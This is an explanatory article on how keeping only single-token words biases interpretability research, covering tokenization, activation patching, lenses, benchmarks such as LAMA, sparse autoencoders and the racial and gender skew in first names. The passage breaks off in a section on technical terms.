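# How keeping only single-token words biases the concepts studied in language model interpretability

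## What is a token, and why do researchers keep only single-token words?

Before text reaches a language model, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each one with a number. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a byte. Each model family has its own tokenizer, so two models may split the same sentence differently.

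Interpretability is the study of how a model arrives at its output, based on examining its internal numbers. Researchers in this field usually need a concept set, which is a list of words, names or word pairs to experiment on, and they often include an item only if its name is one token long. This rule, the single-token filter, makes experiments much easier to run, but it also biases which concepts get studied.

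### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Many current tokenizers use some form of byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression algorithm from 1994 that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to text. Translation systems of the time had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words, but words outside any such list keep appearing in real text. The paper therefore proposed learning a vocabulary of word pieces. The algorithm starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever it occurs, and counts again. Each merge adds one entry to the vocabulary, and the designer's only real choice is how many merges to run.

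Sennrich and colleagues print a short program with a toy corpus in which *newest* occurs six times, *low* five times, *widest* three times and *lower* twice. The program's ten merges, worked out by hand, are shown below. A dot marks the end of a word, and ties go to the pair that the program counted first.

| Merge | Pair | Count | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
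| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· |
| 9 | low + · | 5 | low· |
| 10 | w + i | 3 | wi |

The two frequent words, *newest* and *low*, are now single tokens. *Widest* is still split into *wi*, *d* and *est*, and *lower* into *low*, *e*, *r* and the end mark. Two more merges would complete *widest*, and three more after that would complete *lower*. Whether a word is one token therefore depends on how often it appeared in the tokenizer's training text and when the designer stopped merging, not on what the word means.

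Production tokenizers stop much later, with vocabularies of 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek-3.2, 151,643 for Qwen-3, 199,998 for GPT-OSS and 262,144 for Gemma-3, according to *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026). Their training texts differ too, and both differences affect how many tokens a word becomes. In *How Long Is a Piece of String?*, Roberts, Han and Albanie (2026) found that *antidisestablishmentarianism* ranges from four tokens (the Fuyu model) to nine (the first two Llama generations), with six for GPT-5.

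Capital letters can also change the number of tokens in a word. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) shows *running* as one token in every model it compares. *RUNNING* is still one token in Gemma 2, but two in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 (*RUN*, *NING*) and three in Mistral (*R*, *UN*, *NING*).

Many tokenizers also store the space before a word as part of the token. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the tutorial for an open-source interpretability library, includes an incidental example from the older model GPT-2, where *tokens* is one token after a space but splits into *t*, *ok* and *ens* after an underscore in a function name. Even when both forms are single tokens, they are separate vocabulary entries. *Say Anything but This* (2026) gives the example of *February*, which has one number and vector with a leading space and a different number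 and vector without it. Whether a word is one token therefore depends on the model, the capitalisation and the preceding character.

Sennrich and colleagues did not let merges cross word boundaries, and regular BPE tokenizers generally follow the same rule. This produces two kinds of multi-token concept. A multi-token word is one written word that the tokenizer splits, as Gemma 2 splits *admit* into *ad* and *mit* (*Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues, 2024). A multi-word name, such as *black hole* or *Eiffel Tower*, contains a space. More merges could make *admit* a single token, but *black hole* will always take several unless merges can cross the space, as they can in a variant described in *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025). The single-token filter therefore removes words that are too rare for the vocabulary, and it removes multi-word names however common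 they are.

### What happens to a token inside the model

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. From there on the model maintains one vector per token position, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds to it. A layer has two main parts: attention, which carries information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score per vocabulary token. In the notation of Valois and colleagues, if $h(x)$ is the final vector for a text $x$ and $u(y)$ is the unembedding row for token $y$, the probability that $y$ comes next is

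$$p(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(u(y)^\top h(x)\big).$$

GPT-2 Small, which is popular in tutorials because it is tiny, has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its unembedding therefore has one direction for each token.

To study the intermediate vectors, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads some property from them, such as whether the current word is a verb. They can also use the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and applies the unembedding (after the model's usual final normalisation) to an intermediate vector. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes this as asking which token the model would produce if all later layers contributed nothing. The logit lens works near the output but often fails in earlier layers because, as *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains, early vectors do not yet share the output's coordinates.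 The J-lens, a 2026 refinement, corrects for that change of coordinates.

A probe or a lens shows only that information is present. Activation patching tests whether the model uses it. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies a single internal vector from the first run into the second, and checks how far the output moves. In the TransformerLens notebook both prompts begin "After John and Mary went to the store". In the clean prompt Mary then gives a bottle of milk to someone, and the sensible next word is *John*. In the corrupted prompt John does the giving. The score for *John* minus the score for *Mary* is 4.28 on the clean prompt and −2.74 on the corrupted one. For each patch the notebook computes

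$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}},$$

which is near 0 if the copied vector makes no difference and near 1 if it restores the clean answer. In GPT-2 Small the decisive information stays at the giver's name until layers 7 and 8, where attention moves it to the last position.

### Four reasons for the filter

All of these methods are simplest when a concept fills exactly one position, as the patching example shows. *John* and *Mary* are both single tokens, so the two prompts line up position by position. If the giver in the clean prompt were instead Shakespeare, which a tokenizer in a teaching exercise from Northeastern University splits into *Sh* and *akespeare*, every later token would move one position to the right. Copying position by position would then put the vector for *akespeare* where the other prompt has *gave*, and the vector for *gave* where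 it has *a*, so the patching score would no longer have a clear meaning.

Two papers work around this problem. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models process drug names, keeps only sets of prompts in which the drug names all have the same number of tokens and so do the full texts. This rule is looser than the single-token filter, since a three-token name can pass if its partners also have three, but it still discards data. Together with a requirement on the strength of the effect, it leaves 168 sets. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) keeps prompts of unequal length and matches their positions by interpolating between fixed section headings. The positions then correspond only approximately, and the method needs heavily formatted prompts.

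Scoring is the next convenience. After "The cat sat on the mat." GPT-2 Small assigns *The* a probability of 11.98%, and that one number is the whole result. Suppose instead that the expected answer is *admit* and the model is Gemma 2. The probability is then a product,

$$p(\textit{admit} \mid x) = p(\textit{ad} \mid x)\; p(\textit{mit} \mid x, \textit{ad}),$$

and to get the second factor the researcher has to feed *ad* back into the model. Every extra token multiplies in another number below one, so a comparison between a one-token and a three-token answer also needs some decision about length. First-token scoring, which judges the answer by $p(\textit{ad} \mid x)$ alone, avoids the decision at a price: as Valois and colleagues point out, *ad* is also a token in *advertisement* and *adventure*. *Restaurant*, a single token in the same model, has no such problem. The filter can even enter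 a study through a helper function. The one that TransformerLens provides for looking up an answer's score raises an error if the answer is longer than one token.

Comparisons between single-token answers can also be biased. GPT-2 Small has a built-in bias toward common tokens, visible once the library has rearranged the weights, and this alone makes *John* about 3.7 times as likely as *Mary*. The bias cancels out of the patching ratio above, but not from a raw comparison of probabilities.

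A lens has a stricter limit than a scoring rule because it outputs a ranking of the vocabulary, and the unembedding has one row per vocabulary token. A concept without its own row cannot appear in the ranking. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, give the example of a prompt that describes an object whose gravity traps light and asks what its boundary is called. To answer *event horizon*, a model should first identify *black hole*. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks *black* eighth, but the ranking cannot include *black hole*, and *black* could equally be part of *black coffee*. Averaging the directions for *black* and *hole* does not solve this, since the average is the same for *hole black*. Researchers who study only single-token words avoid the problem, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which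 introduced the J-lens, acknowledges this restriction as a shortcoming of the method.

Finally, a researcher who trains a probe has to choose which vector to read. If *table* is one token, each layer holds one vector for it. Busigin and Pinter (2026) note in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* that the word can also enter the model as *ta* and *ble*, which gives two vectors per layer, neither of them obviously "the" vector for *table*. Researchers usually choose the vector at the last piece, because each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the last piece is the first position with access to the whole word. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, likewise treats the final token of *Eiffel Tower* as the place where a model can retrieve the fact that the tower is in Paris.

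The evidence mostly favours using the last token to study a multi-token word. In one medical model, *What's in a Name?* finds a peak patching effect of 0.176 at the last token of a drug name and 0.0035 at the first. But the effect at the second-to-last token peaks at 0.086, so a probe on the last token alone may miss relevant information. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also reports that in GPT-2 XL the last token stands out more when researchers measure probabilities than when they measure differences between scores. Researchers avoid these questions by using single-token words, which leave no choice of token to make.

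Some studies need the filter. Busigin and Pinter study detokenization, the process by which a model combines the pieces of a word into one internal representation. They split words that have their own token and compare the result with the unsplit original. This comparison is impossible for a word that the tokenizer always splits, as they acknowledge, so they restrict their main experiments to 8,933 single-token English words.

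### Selection bias

Selection bias arises when the items a researcher keeps differ systematically from the items the conclusion is about. The single-token filter introduces this bias because BPE assigns whole-word tokens by frequency, so the words that survive are the ones that appeared most often in the tokenizer's training text. Randomly losing half the word list, by contrast, would make estimates less precise without biasing them. Roberts and colleagues found that the 5,000 most frequent English words average well above 0.75 words per token for Claude and Gemini, whereas words drawn at random from the dictionary database WordNet average only 0.35 to 0.45 across the tokenizers they tested.

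Keeping only single-token words can bias conclusions about how a model represents "words" or "concepts" in general. The size of the error depends on what share of the concepts the filter removes and how differently the model treats them. If the model treats them just like the rest, the error is zero, even if many are missing and their words differ systematically from those kept. There is also no bias if a researcher draws conclusions only about single-token words.

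## Which datasets and tools leave out multi-token concepts?

Interpretability studies leave out multi-token concepts, or measure them only partly, in three ways. Some researchers apply a hard filter, removing these concepts from the concept set before the experiment. Others keep them but use first-token scoring, which measures only the start of each name. Still others apply no rule of their own but use a tool that can output only single tokens from the model's vocabulary. A hard filter changes which concepts a study covers, whereas first-token scoring adds measurement error.

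### Hard filters

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), an early test of how many facts a language model picks up in training. The test turns each fact into a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and the model ranks candidate words for the gap. LAMA has 51,329 items from four sources, and every answer is a single token. The subject of the sentence can be any length, as in "Border TV is owned by ___", where the answer is *ITV*.

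One of the sources, Google-RE, covers five relations. Petroni and colleagues used three (birthplace, birth date and place of death) and dropped the other two because most of their answers were longer than one token. Generating a longer answer requires choosing extra settings, such as how many partial answers to track and how to correct for length. Petroni and colleagues argue that these settings "obscure the knowledge we are trying to measure".

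The models being compared had very different vocabularies, from about 30,000 tokens in BERT to about 800,000 in ELMo (two language models of the time). To make the comparison fair, every model chose only from the roughly 21,000 tokens that all of them shared. In practice, the rule therefore excluded even a name that ELMo stored as a single token if BERT split it.

The filter probably makes the scores higher than they would be on a full set of facts. The larger version of BERT ranked the right answer first 32.3% of the time on T-REx, the biggest of the four sources, and it did better when the answer occurred more often in its training text. Frequent words are also more likely to have their own token, so the facts that the filter removed were probably harder on average. Petroni and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because a model that fails on one phrasing of a question may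 succeed on another, but that argument applies only to the facts in the test.

Other researchers adopted the single-token rule. *Knowledge-Aware Language Model Pretraining* (2020) describes LAMA as keeping only answers that are one token for the model being tested, "to avoid the influence of decoding". Under that version of the rule, models with different tokenizers answer different sets of questions, so their scores are not strictly comparable. *Prompting as Probing* (2022) observes that most existing approaches still tested only entities with a single-token label. The restriction was no longer necessary by then, because methods from 2020 could handle longer answers. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) points to those methods and criticises LAMA because multi-token concepts are very common in many languages other than English.

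Hard filters are just as common in studies of a model's internal workings. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified a circuit of 26 attention heads, the units that make up attention layers, that GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads detect that *John* has already appeared, some steer attention away from *John*, and others copy the remaining name, *Mary*, to the output. The study built its sentences by filling 15 templates with 100 English first names and 20 common words for places and objects, each one token long.

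Their reason is "to ensure proper sequence alignment computation of the mean activations". To test whether a head matters, they replace its output at one position with its average output at that position over many sentences that fill the same template with random names. As in the patching example, a two-token name would shift every later position, so the average would mix outputs from different words.

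This argument justifies using names of equal length, but it doesn't require them to be single tokens. A set of only two-token names would line up just as well, and the drug-name study described earlier matched lengths in this way. The scoring favours single tokens here, because the main measure is again the difference between the two names' scores.

The filter may also affect the circuit itself. One head copies information about *John* onto the token that follows it, and later heads use that information to recognise the repetition. Because the names are single tokens, the following token is an ordinary word such as *went*. If the name had two tokens, the following token would be the second token of the name, so at least this part of the circuit would have to work differently.

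The task has since become a standard test case, and researchers who reuse it also adopt its single-token filter. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of why GPT-2 Small sometimes gets these sentences wrong, gives as one reason for choosing the task that "the right answer is a single token, so success is easy to score".

In work on the linear representation hypothesis, the single-token rule is part of a definition. The hypothesis holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in its vector space. Park and colleagues (2023) made this precise with counterfactual word pairs, which are pairs of words that differ in a single concept, such as *king* and *queen* for male and female. In the account that Valois and colleagues give of the method, the researcher subtracts one unembedding row from the other for each pair, adds up the differences and scales the result to length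 one:

$$s_C = \frac{\sum_i \big(u(y_i^{1}) - u(y_i^{0})\big)}{\big\lVert \sum_i \big(u(y_i^{1}) - u(y_i^{0})\big) \big\rVert}.$$

Here $y_i^{0}$ and $y_i^{1}$ are the two words of pair $i$. To compare concepts $A$ and $B$, the method computes $s_A^\top M s_B$, where $M$ is the inverse covariance matrix of the unembedding rows. This choice of $M$ is meant to put unrelated concepts at right angles.

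A word that the tokenizer splits has no unembedding row of its own, so the subtraction is undefined. A researcher could rerun the *John* and *Mary* experiment with matched two-token names, but including split words here would require changing the method. The definition is also limited to the final vector, just before the unembedding, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

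Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, identify the reliance on single-token pairs as a weakness. They instead use differences between internal activations, which a model produces for text of any length. Valois and colleagues report that, for most models, single-token words make up less than 1% of the entries in a multilingual version of WordNet. The figure for English alone should be higher.

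### First-token scoring

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) kept long names but scored only the beginning of each. They investigated whether a model completes "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" by first working out internally that the singer is Stevie Wonder and then retrieving his mother's name. Their dataset contains 45,595 such prompts, and they tested three sizes of LLaMA-2.

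To detect the first step, they took the vector $x^l$ at layer $l$ and at the last token of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'", and applied the logit lens to it:

$$\text{EntRec}^l = \log \operatorname{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(x^l)\, W_U\big)_{\text{first token of "Stevie Wonder"}}$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The "entity recall" score is the log probability that the lens assigns to the first token of the name. Yang and colleagues then replaced 'Superstition' with a song by someone else, such as 'Thriller', and checked which prompt gave the higher score. At the best layer, the original prompt scored higher in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

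They defend the shortcut by arguing that a model writes a name one token at a time, so it would have to produce the first token next. They also ran a control experiment that they say supports the score as a reasonable proxy, and they call it an approximation in their limitations section.

The approximation seems acceptable for this experiment. *Stevie Wonder* begins with the same token as *Stevie Nicks*, so a high score alone would not show which singer the model is representing. But the experiment compares the same token across two prompts, and 'Superstition' should not evoke Stevie Nicks. Any general preference for a common token also affects both prompts equally.

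The shortcut is riskier in Yang and colleagues' test of the second step. They change the vector slightly in the direction that raises the entity recall score, then check whether the model's answer moves closer to its answer for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, the answer moved closer for 64% of prompts in the smallest model and 61% in the largest, compared with 50% by chance. They conclude that the evidence for this step is only moderate and does not improve with model size. However, the change pushes the vector towards the first token of the name, which may not be the same as pushing it towards Stevie Wonder. The weak result could mean that models rarely use the intermediate answer, or that the intervention often failed to target it.

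The clear advantage of first-token scoring over a hard filter is that it keeps people with long names in the data. A later researcher with a better scoring method could rerun the analysis on the same prompts, but would have to collect the facts that LAMA dropped again.

### The J-lens

The J-lens is the most prominent current tool with a vocabulary limit. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, defines it in two steps. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. A small change to this vector also changes the final-layer vectors at the same position and at all later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. The researchers compute it on a thousand prompts and average over prompts and positions:

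$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; s \ge t}{\text{average}}\; \frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

Here $L$ is the final layer, and $s$ is position $t$ or any later one. The average is meant to capture what a vector generally disposes the model to say, now or later, and to cancel out what it does in one particular sentence. To read a vector, the lens multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the usual output steps:

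$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

The vocabulary limit described earlier comes entirely from $W_U$. $J_\ell$ turns one vector into another of the same size, but $W_U$ has one row per token, so the lens has one direction per token, the corresponding row of $W_U J_\ell$. The Anthropic paper acknowledges that a concept whose name takes several tokens therefore has no direction, and gives the example of *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in text that a model reads. The lens shows *prompt* and *injection* as separate entries, and the person reading the list has to recognise that they belong together. An appendix proposes directions for longer words and phrases, which the researchers expect others to improve on.

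The limit may have affected the paper's own results. Its main intervention swaps one concept for another by exchanging the vector's components along two token directions. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, but after *spider* is swapped for *ant* it answers 6. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps produced the expected answer, and 101 did at double strength. Swaps failed more often when the original concept's direction was only weakly active, and number words did poorly. The researchers suspect that some swaps failed because the model's representation of a concept does not match any single token's direction. Number words do have their own tokens, so if this explains their failures, a single-token name does not guarantee that the lens has found the right direction.

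The paper also applies a hard filter when it compares the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens (a variant of the logit lens trained to predict the model's final output). The comparison uses six groups of prompts that each require a known intermediate concept, and it includes only intermediates that are single-token words. The J-lens recovered these concepts best in all six groups. The ranking is fair because all three lenses share the same vocabulary, but the recovery rates cannot be extended to concepts that none of them could have named.

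Token directions may still be worth studying, because they affect what the model reports far more than their small share of a concept's vector suggests. The researchers split the model's vector for a concept into a part built from 16 token directions and a remainder. The token part typically accounts for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. When they asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it, swapping only the token part put the substitute among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the remainder. The experiment somewhat favours token directions, because the model had to answer in a single word.

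According to a public review that Anthropic requested, the evidence for stored intermediate steps is convincing, but the lens only approximates those steps. For example, many models split numbers into separate digits, but a model that computes twenty-two on the way to an answer probably still has a direction for it. Errors from this approximation are likely to do more damage, according to the review, when researchers alter a vector than when they only read it.

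In an independent replication on GPT-2, the J-lens recovered the model's next token less well than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. This is weak evidence against the original results because the models are tiny by current standards, the replication fitted its lens on at most 150 text sequences, and Anthropic's paper reports that the J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. But the J-lens also did worse than the logit lens on tokens further ahead, where it should have an advantage. These results don't affect the vocabulary limit, which the logit lens shares.

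### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are a popular alternative that needs no list of names. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each of a model's internal vectors from a few directions, called features, in a large dictionary. Researchers work out what each feature stands for afterwards, usually by looking at the texts that activate it, so a feature could in principle stand for *black hole* or *prompt injection*.

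In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) examined RES-JB, a widely used set of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 Small. They estimate that 35 to 45% of its features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens. They suspect that these features reflect token statistics in the training data more than anything interesting in the model.

Their explanation starts from the observation that the last few tokens largely determine the model's internal vector, even in deep layers. Some short sequences are also more than a million times as common as others in the training text. An autoencoder trained to keep its average error low can therefore benefit from devoting many features to the most common sequences. RES-JB reconstructs frequent tokens more accurately than rare ones, as expected under this explanation.

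The resulting bias has no cut-off at one token, as the single-token filter does, but frequency still influences which concepts are easy to find. A common two-token word can get its own feature, and Dooms and Wilhelm saw features for token pairs more often in later layers, where attention has had more steps to combine the tokens. A rare technical term is at a disadvantage however many tokens it has.

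Dooms and Wilhelm also propose a remedy, which is to give the autoencoder a lookup table with one stored vector per token:

$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(a) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t).$$

Here $a$ is the vector to rebuild, $f(a)$ contains the feature activations, $W_{\text{dec}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ map these back to a vector, and $t$ is the current token. Because the table supplies the part that depends only on the token, the features can specialise in the rest. With the table, fewer than 5% of features responded strongly to any single token. The features also scored as more complex in a blind rating of 20 features per autoencoder, though Dooms and Wilhelm caution that this sample is small. Most of their experiments use GPT-2 Small, with a preliminary test of the table on the larger Pythia 1.4B. The share of token-level features in current models could therefore be quite different.

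The table below lists the main cases and whether each study reported what it lost.

| Study | Form of filter | What was kept | Was the loss reported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petroni and colleagues (LAMA) | Hard filter on answers | 51,329 items with single-token answers | Partly: they give a reason and mention two dropped relations, but no total |
| Wang and colleagues | Hard filter on names, places and objects | 100 first names and 20 common words | Partly: they give the rule and a reason, but no count of excluded words |
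| Park and colleagues | Hard filter on word pairs | Pairs in which both words are single tokens | Later papers describe it as a limitation |
| Yang and colleagues | First-token scoring | All 45,595 prompts, with each intermediate name scored by its first token | Yes, as an approximation |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (J-lens) | Tool limited to the token vocabulary, plus a hard filter in the lens comparison | One direction per token | Yes, as a limitation of the lens |
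| Dooms and Wilhelm (sparse autoencoders) | None | Any feature the autoencoder learns, with a bias towards common tokens and token pairs | Yes: they estimate the size of the bias |

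## Which English words, names and technical terms does the filter remove?

The single-token filter removes from about 5% to more than 99% of words, depending on how one counts them. Valois and colleagues report the highest figure, for the Open Multilingual WordNet, where single-token words make up under 1% of entries for most models. This resource links dictionaries in many languages, and each of its entries is a lemma, the base form of a word, such as *run* for *ran* and *running*.

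The figure is a poor guide to English. Most models' vocabularies cover English better than other languages, so the foreign entries lower the share. The resource also includes compounds and set phrases, which account for most entries of five or more tokens. Every entry counts once, so an obscure word has as much weight as *house*.

Counts for English alone are higher. Busigin and Pinter merged three public lists into 338,850 lower-case English word forms and ran each model's tokenizer on them. GPT-2 has a single token for 7,521 of these forms (2.2%), Llama 2 for 8,933 (2.6%) and Gemma 2 for 28,006 (8.3%). The largest list comes from web text and probably contains many misspellings, so a cleaner list would give a higher share. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) compared 189,558 base words from a Scrabble dictionary with 38 vocabularies. About a third of the words had their own token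 in at least one vocabulary. The rest had no token of their own in any of them, so switching between these tokenizers would not recover those words.

In running text, by contrast, very few words are split. Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *SuperBPE*, trained an ordinary BPE tokenizer with 200,000 tokens and found that it packs 4.45 bytes of text into each token on average. If every word had its own token, the figure would be 4.68. The number of tokens per word is therefore

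$$\frac{4.68}{4.45} \approx 1.05,$$

or about 105 tokens for every 100 words. Since each split word adds at least one extra token, the tokenizer splits at most about five words in a hundred.

| Words counted | Tokenizer | Share that are one token |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entries in many languages | Most models tested | Under 1% |
| 338,850 English word forms | GPT-2 | 2.2% |
| 338,850 English word forms | Llama 2 | 2.6% |
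| 338,850 English word forms | Gemma 2 | 8.3% |
| Words in running text | BPE with 200,000 tokens | About 95% or more |

Dictionary counts are more relevant to interpretability than counts from running text. A concept set usually includes each concept once, however often people mention it, and much of running text consists of words like *the* and *of* that few researchers want to study as concepts. But a concept set doesn't need to cover a whole dictionary, so the more useful number is the share of a particular list that the filter removes. A researcher can measure this by running the tokenizer on that list.

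### Frequent, short and general words

The filter keeps mostly common words, but tokenizers differ in how quickly they start to split rarer ones. Roberts and colleagues found that, among the 10,000 most frequent English words, the Claude and Gemini tokenizers fall to about 0.75 words per token only near the end of the list, while DeepSeek's and Mistral's average closer to 0.6 over the whole list.

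Surviving words also tend to be short, partly because frequent words are usually short. *Revisiting the Optimality of Word Lengths* (2023) compared several explanations of word length and found that frequency had the strongest correlation with it in every language except English, where another measure did better. Longer words also need more merges to become one token. Each merge joins two symbols, so a ten-letter word needs nine, although it shares many of them with other words.

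Word length only partly explains how many tokens a word is split into. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) paired real words with invented words that had the same number of letters, and its BPE tokenizer tended to split the invented ones into slightly more tokens.

This overlap between length and token count can mislead a researcher who compares single-token words with multi-token words. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 39 model configurations on finding words that satisfy spelling constraints. Longer words were harder, and they also had more tokens. The correlation between length and success was −0.446 with token count held constant, while the correlation between token count and success was −0.110 with length held constant. A researcher who simply compared one-token and three-token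 words would have attributed to the tokenizer a difficulty that came mostly from length. Because the task is about spelling, the relative effects of length and token count may differ for tasks about meaning.

Whether the filter removes a word depends less closely on the word's structure. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives the examples *girlfriend*, which is split into *girl* and *friend*, and *organizing*, which is split into *organ* and *izing*. But *measurement* is one token despite its suffix. The filter removes compounds and words with added endings more often mainly because they are rarer than the words they come from. The occurrences of *organize*, for example, are divided among several forms, including *organizing*, and the tokenizer counts each form separately.

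People use general words such as *dog* more often than specific ones such as *dachshund* because general words apply to more things, so the filter is more likely to keep them. A concept set built with the filter will therefore lean towards broad everyday categories, and it can lose some concepts entirely. For example, Valois and colleagues can link the concept *vegetarian* only to multi-token words, such as *meatless* and *herbivore*.

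### First names

A rule that selects first names by frequency also selects them by race and gender. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied 3,757 US first names. They labelled each name with the gender more common among babies given that name in 1990, and with the racial group that people with that name most often reported in mortgage records. They then tokenized the names with four models and counted how often each name appeared in reconstructions of the models' training texts.

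In the text that stands in for GPT-2's training data, the median white male name occurs 13,593 times and the median Hispanic female name 679 times. Frequent names were much more likely to be single tokens, with rank correlations between 0.63 (T5) and 0.835 (BERT). The table shows the percentage of names in each group that are single tokens.

| Group | BERT | GPT-2 | T5 | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
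| White male | 61.9 | 53.5 | 32.8 | 59.0 |
| Black male | 56.3 | 43.8 | 21.9 | 53.1 |
| Asian male | 33.1 | 37.6 | 19.8 | 39.2 |
| Hispanic male | 32.9 | 24.3 | 11.9 | 33.7 |
| White female | 30.8 | 21.1 | 12.2 | 26.2 |
| Asian female | 21.8 | 25.0 | 19.9 | 30.8 |
| Hispanic female | 12.2 | 8.5 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Black female | 8.1 | 54.1 | 2.7 | 16.2 |

The GPT-2 figure for Black female names is probably a mistake, because it contradicts Wolfe and Caliskan's own statement that white male names are the most likely to be single tokens in every model, and because Black female names are among the rarest in GPT-2's training text.

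An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, found a similar skew among 5,748 first names from US voter files. They also noticed that Asian names are often single tokens in GPT-2, and they suspect this is because the names are short. Asian names in their data average 4.4 letters, compared with about 6.5 for Black names and 6.4 for Hispanic names.

The skew limited An and Rudinger's own experiment, which called for 30 single-token names for each combination of race and gender. With GPT-2's tokenizer they found 30 each for white men and white women, but only 12 Black female, 10 Asian female, 9 Hispanic male and 8 Hispanic female names. These counts may be somewhat too low for names in the middle of a sentence. GPT-2 often has a separate token for a word with its leading space, and An and Rudinger may have tested names without the space, since they show *Nancy* split into *N* and *ancy*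 with no space in front.

They mainly wanted to know whether token count affects how a model treats a name, independently of race and gender. They used Social IQa, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations in which the right answer should not depend on anyone's name. They swapped different names into the questions, generated millions of wrong answers, and recorded how often the model chose a wrong answer containing a particular word. With the name Nichelle, the model chose wrong answers containing *violent* 183 times out of 5,457. For BERT, they profiled each of 686 names using these rates for 736 words.

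An and Rudinger then tested whether they could tell two groups of names apart by their profiles. They averaged three random profiles from each group and assigned every name to the nearer average. This method should be right about half the time if the model treats both groups alike. For BERT, accuracy was close to 100% in almost all comparisons, including those between names of the same race and gender but different token counts. Race also had a separate effect, since the method perfectly separated single-token Black female names from single-token white female names. The results for GPT-2 and RoBERTa were similar but weaker.

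The experiment doesn't show that splitting a name causes the different treatment, because split names are also rarer, and An and Rudinger matched the groups on race and gender but not on frequency. A model might treat a rare name differently because the name appeared less often in its training data. This distinction matters little for the filter, which removes the split names in either case.

Wolfe and Caliskan placed every name in the same 1,000 sentences from Reddit and measured how much the models' internal vectors for it changed from one sentence to the next. The vectors changed less for names split into several tokens. In a middle layer of GPT-2, the average similarity between a name's vectors in different sentences was 0.826 for split names and 0.736 for single-token ones. Rarer names showed the same pattern, so frequency could again explain the difference instead.

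Their further claim that models overfit rare names is now doubtful. It relied partly on a finding that the vectors of rare names move further from their starting point as they pass through the layers. *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (Wolfe, 2022) reported a bug in that measurement, and the correlation with frequency was no longer statistically significant after the correction. The erratum does not affect the table above or the comparison across sentences.

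A list of single-token names is therefore a poor basis for measuring racial or gender bias. Such a list is probably less of a problem in a study like the GPT-2 circuit analysis described earlier, which is about how a model copies a name rather than what it associates with the person. All four models in the table are several years old and have fairly small vocabularies. A larger vocabulary should include more names from every group as single tokens, but it would still favour the same groups because their names appear more often in text.

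### Technical terms and place names

The filter is especially likely to remove technical terms, because they are rare in general text and many of them, such as *myocardial infarction*, contain a space. Roberts and colleagues found that general essays averaged about 25% more characters per token than recent scientific papers. Vocabulary explains only part of this gap, because scientific papers also contain formulas, symbols and references.

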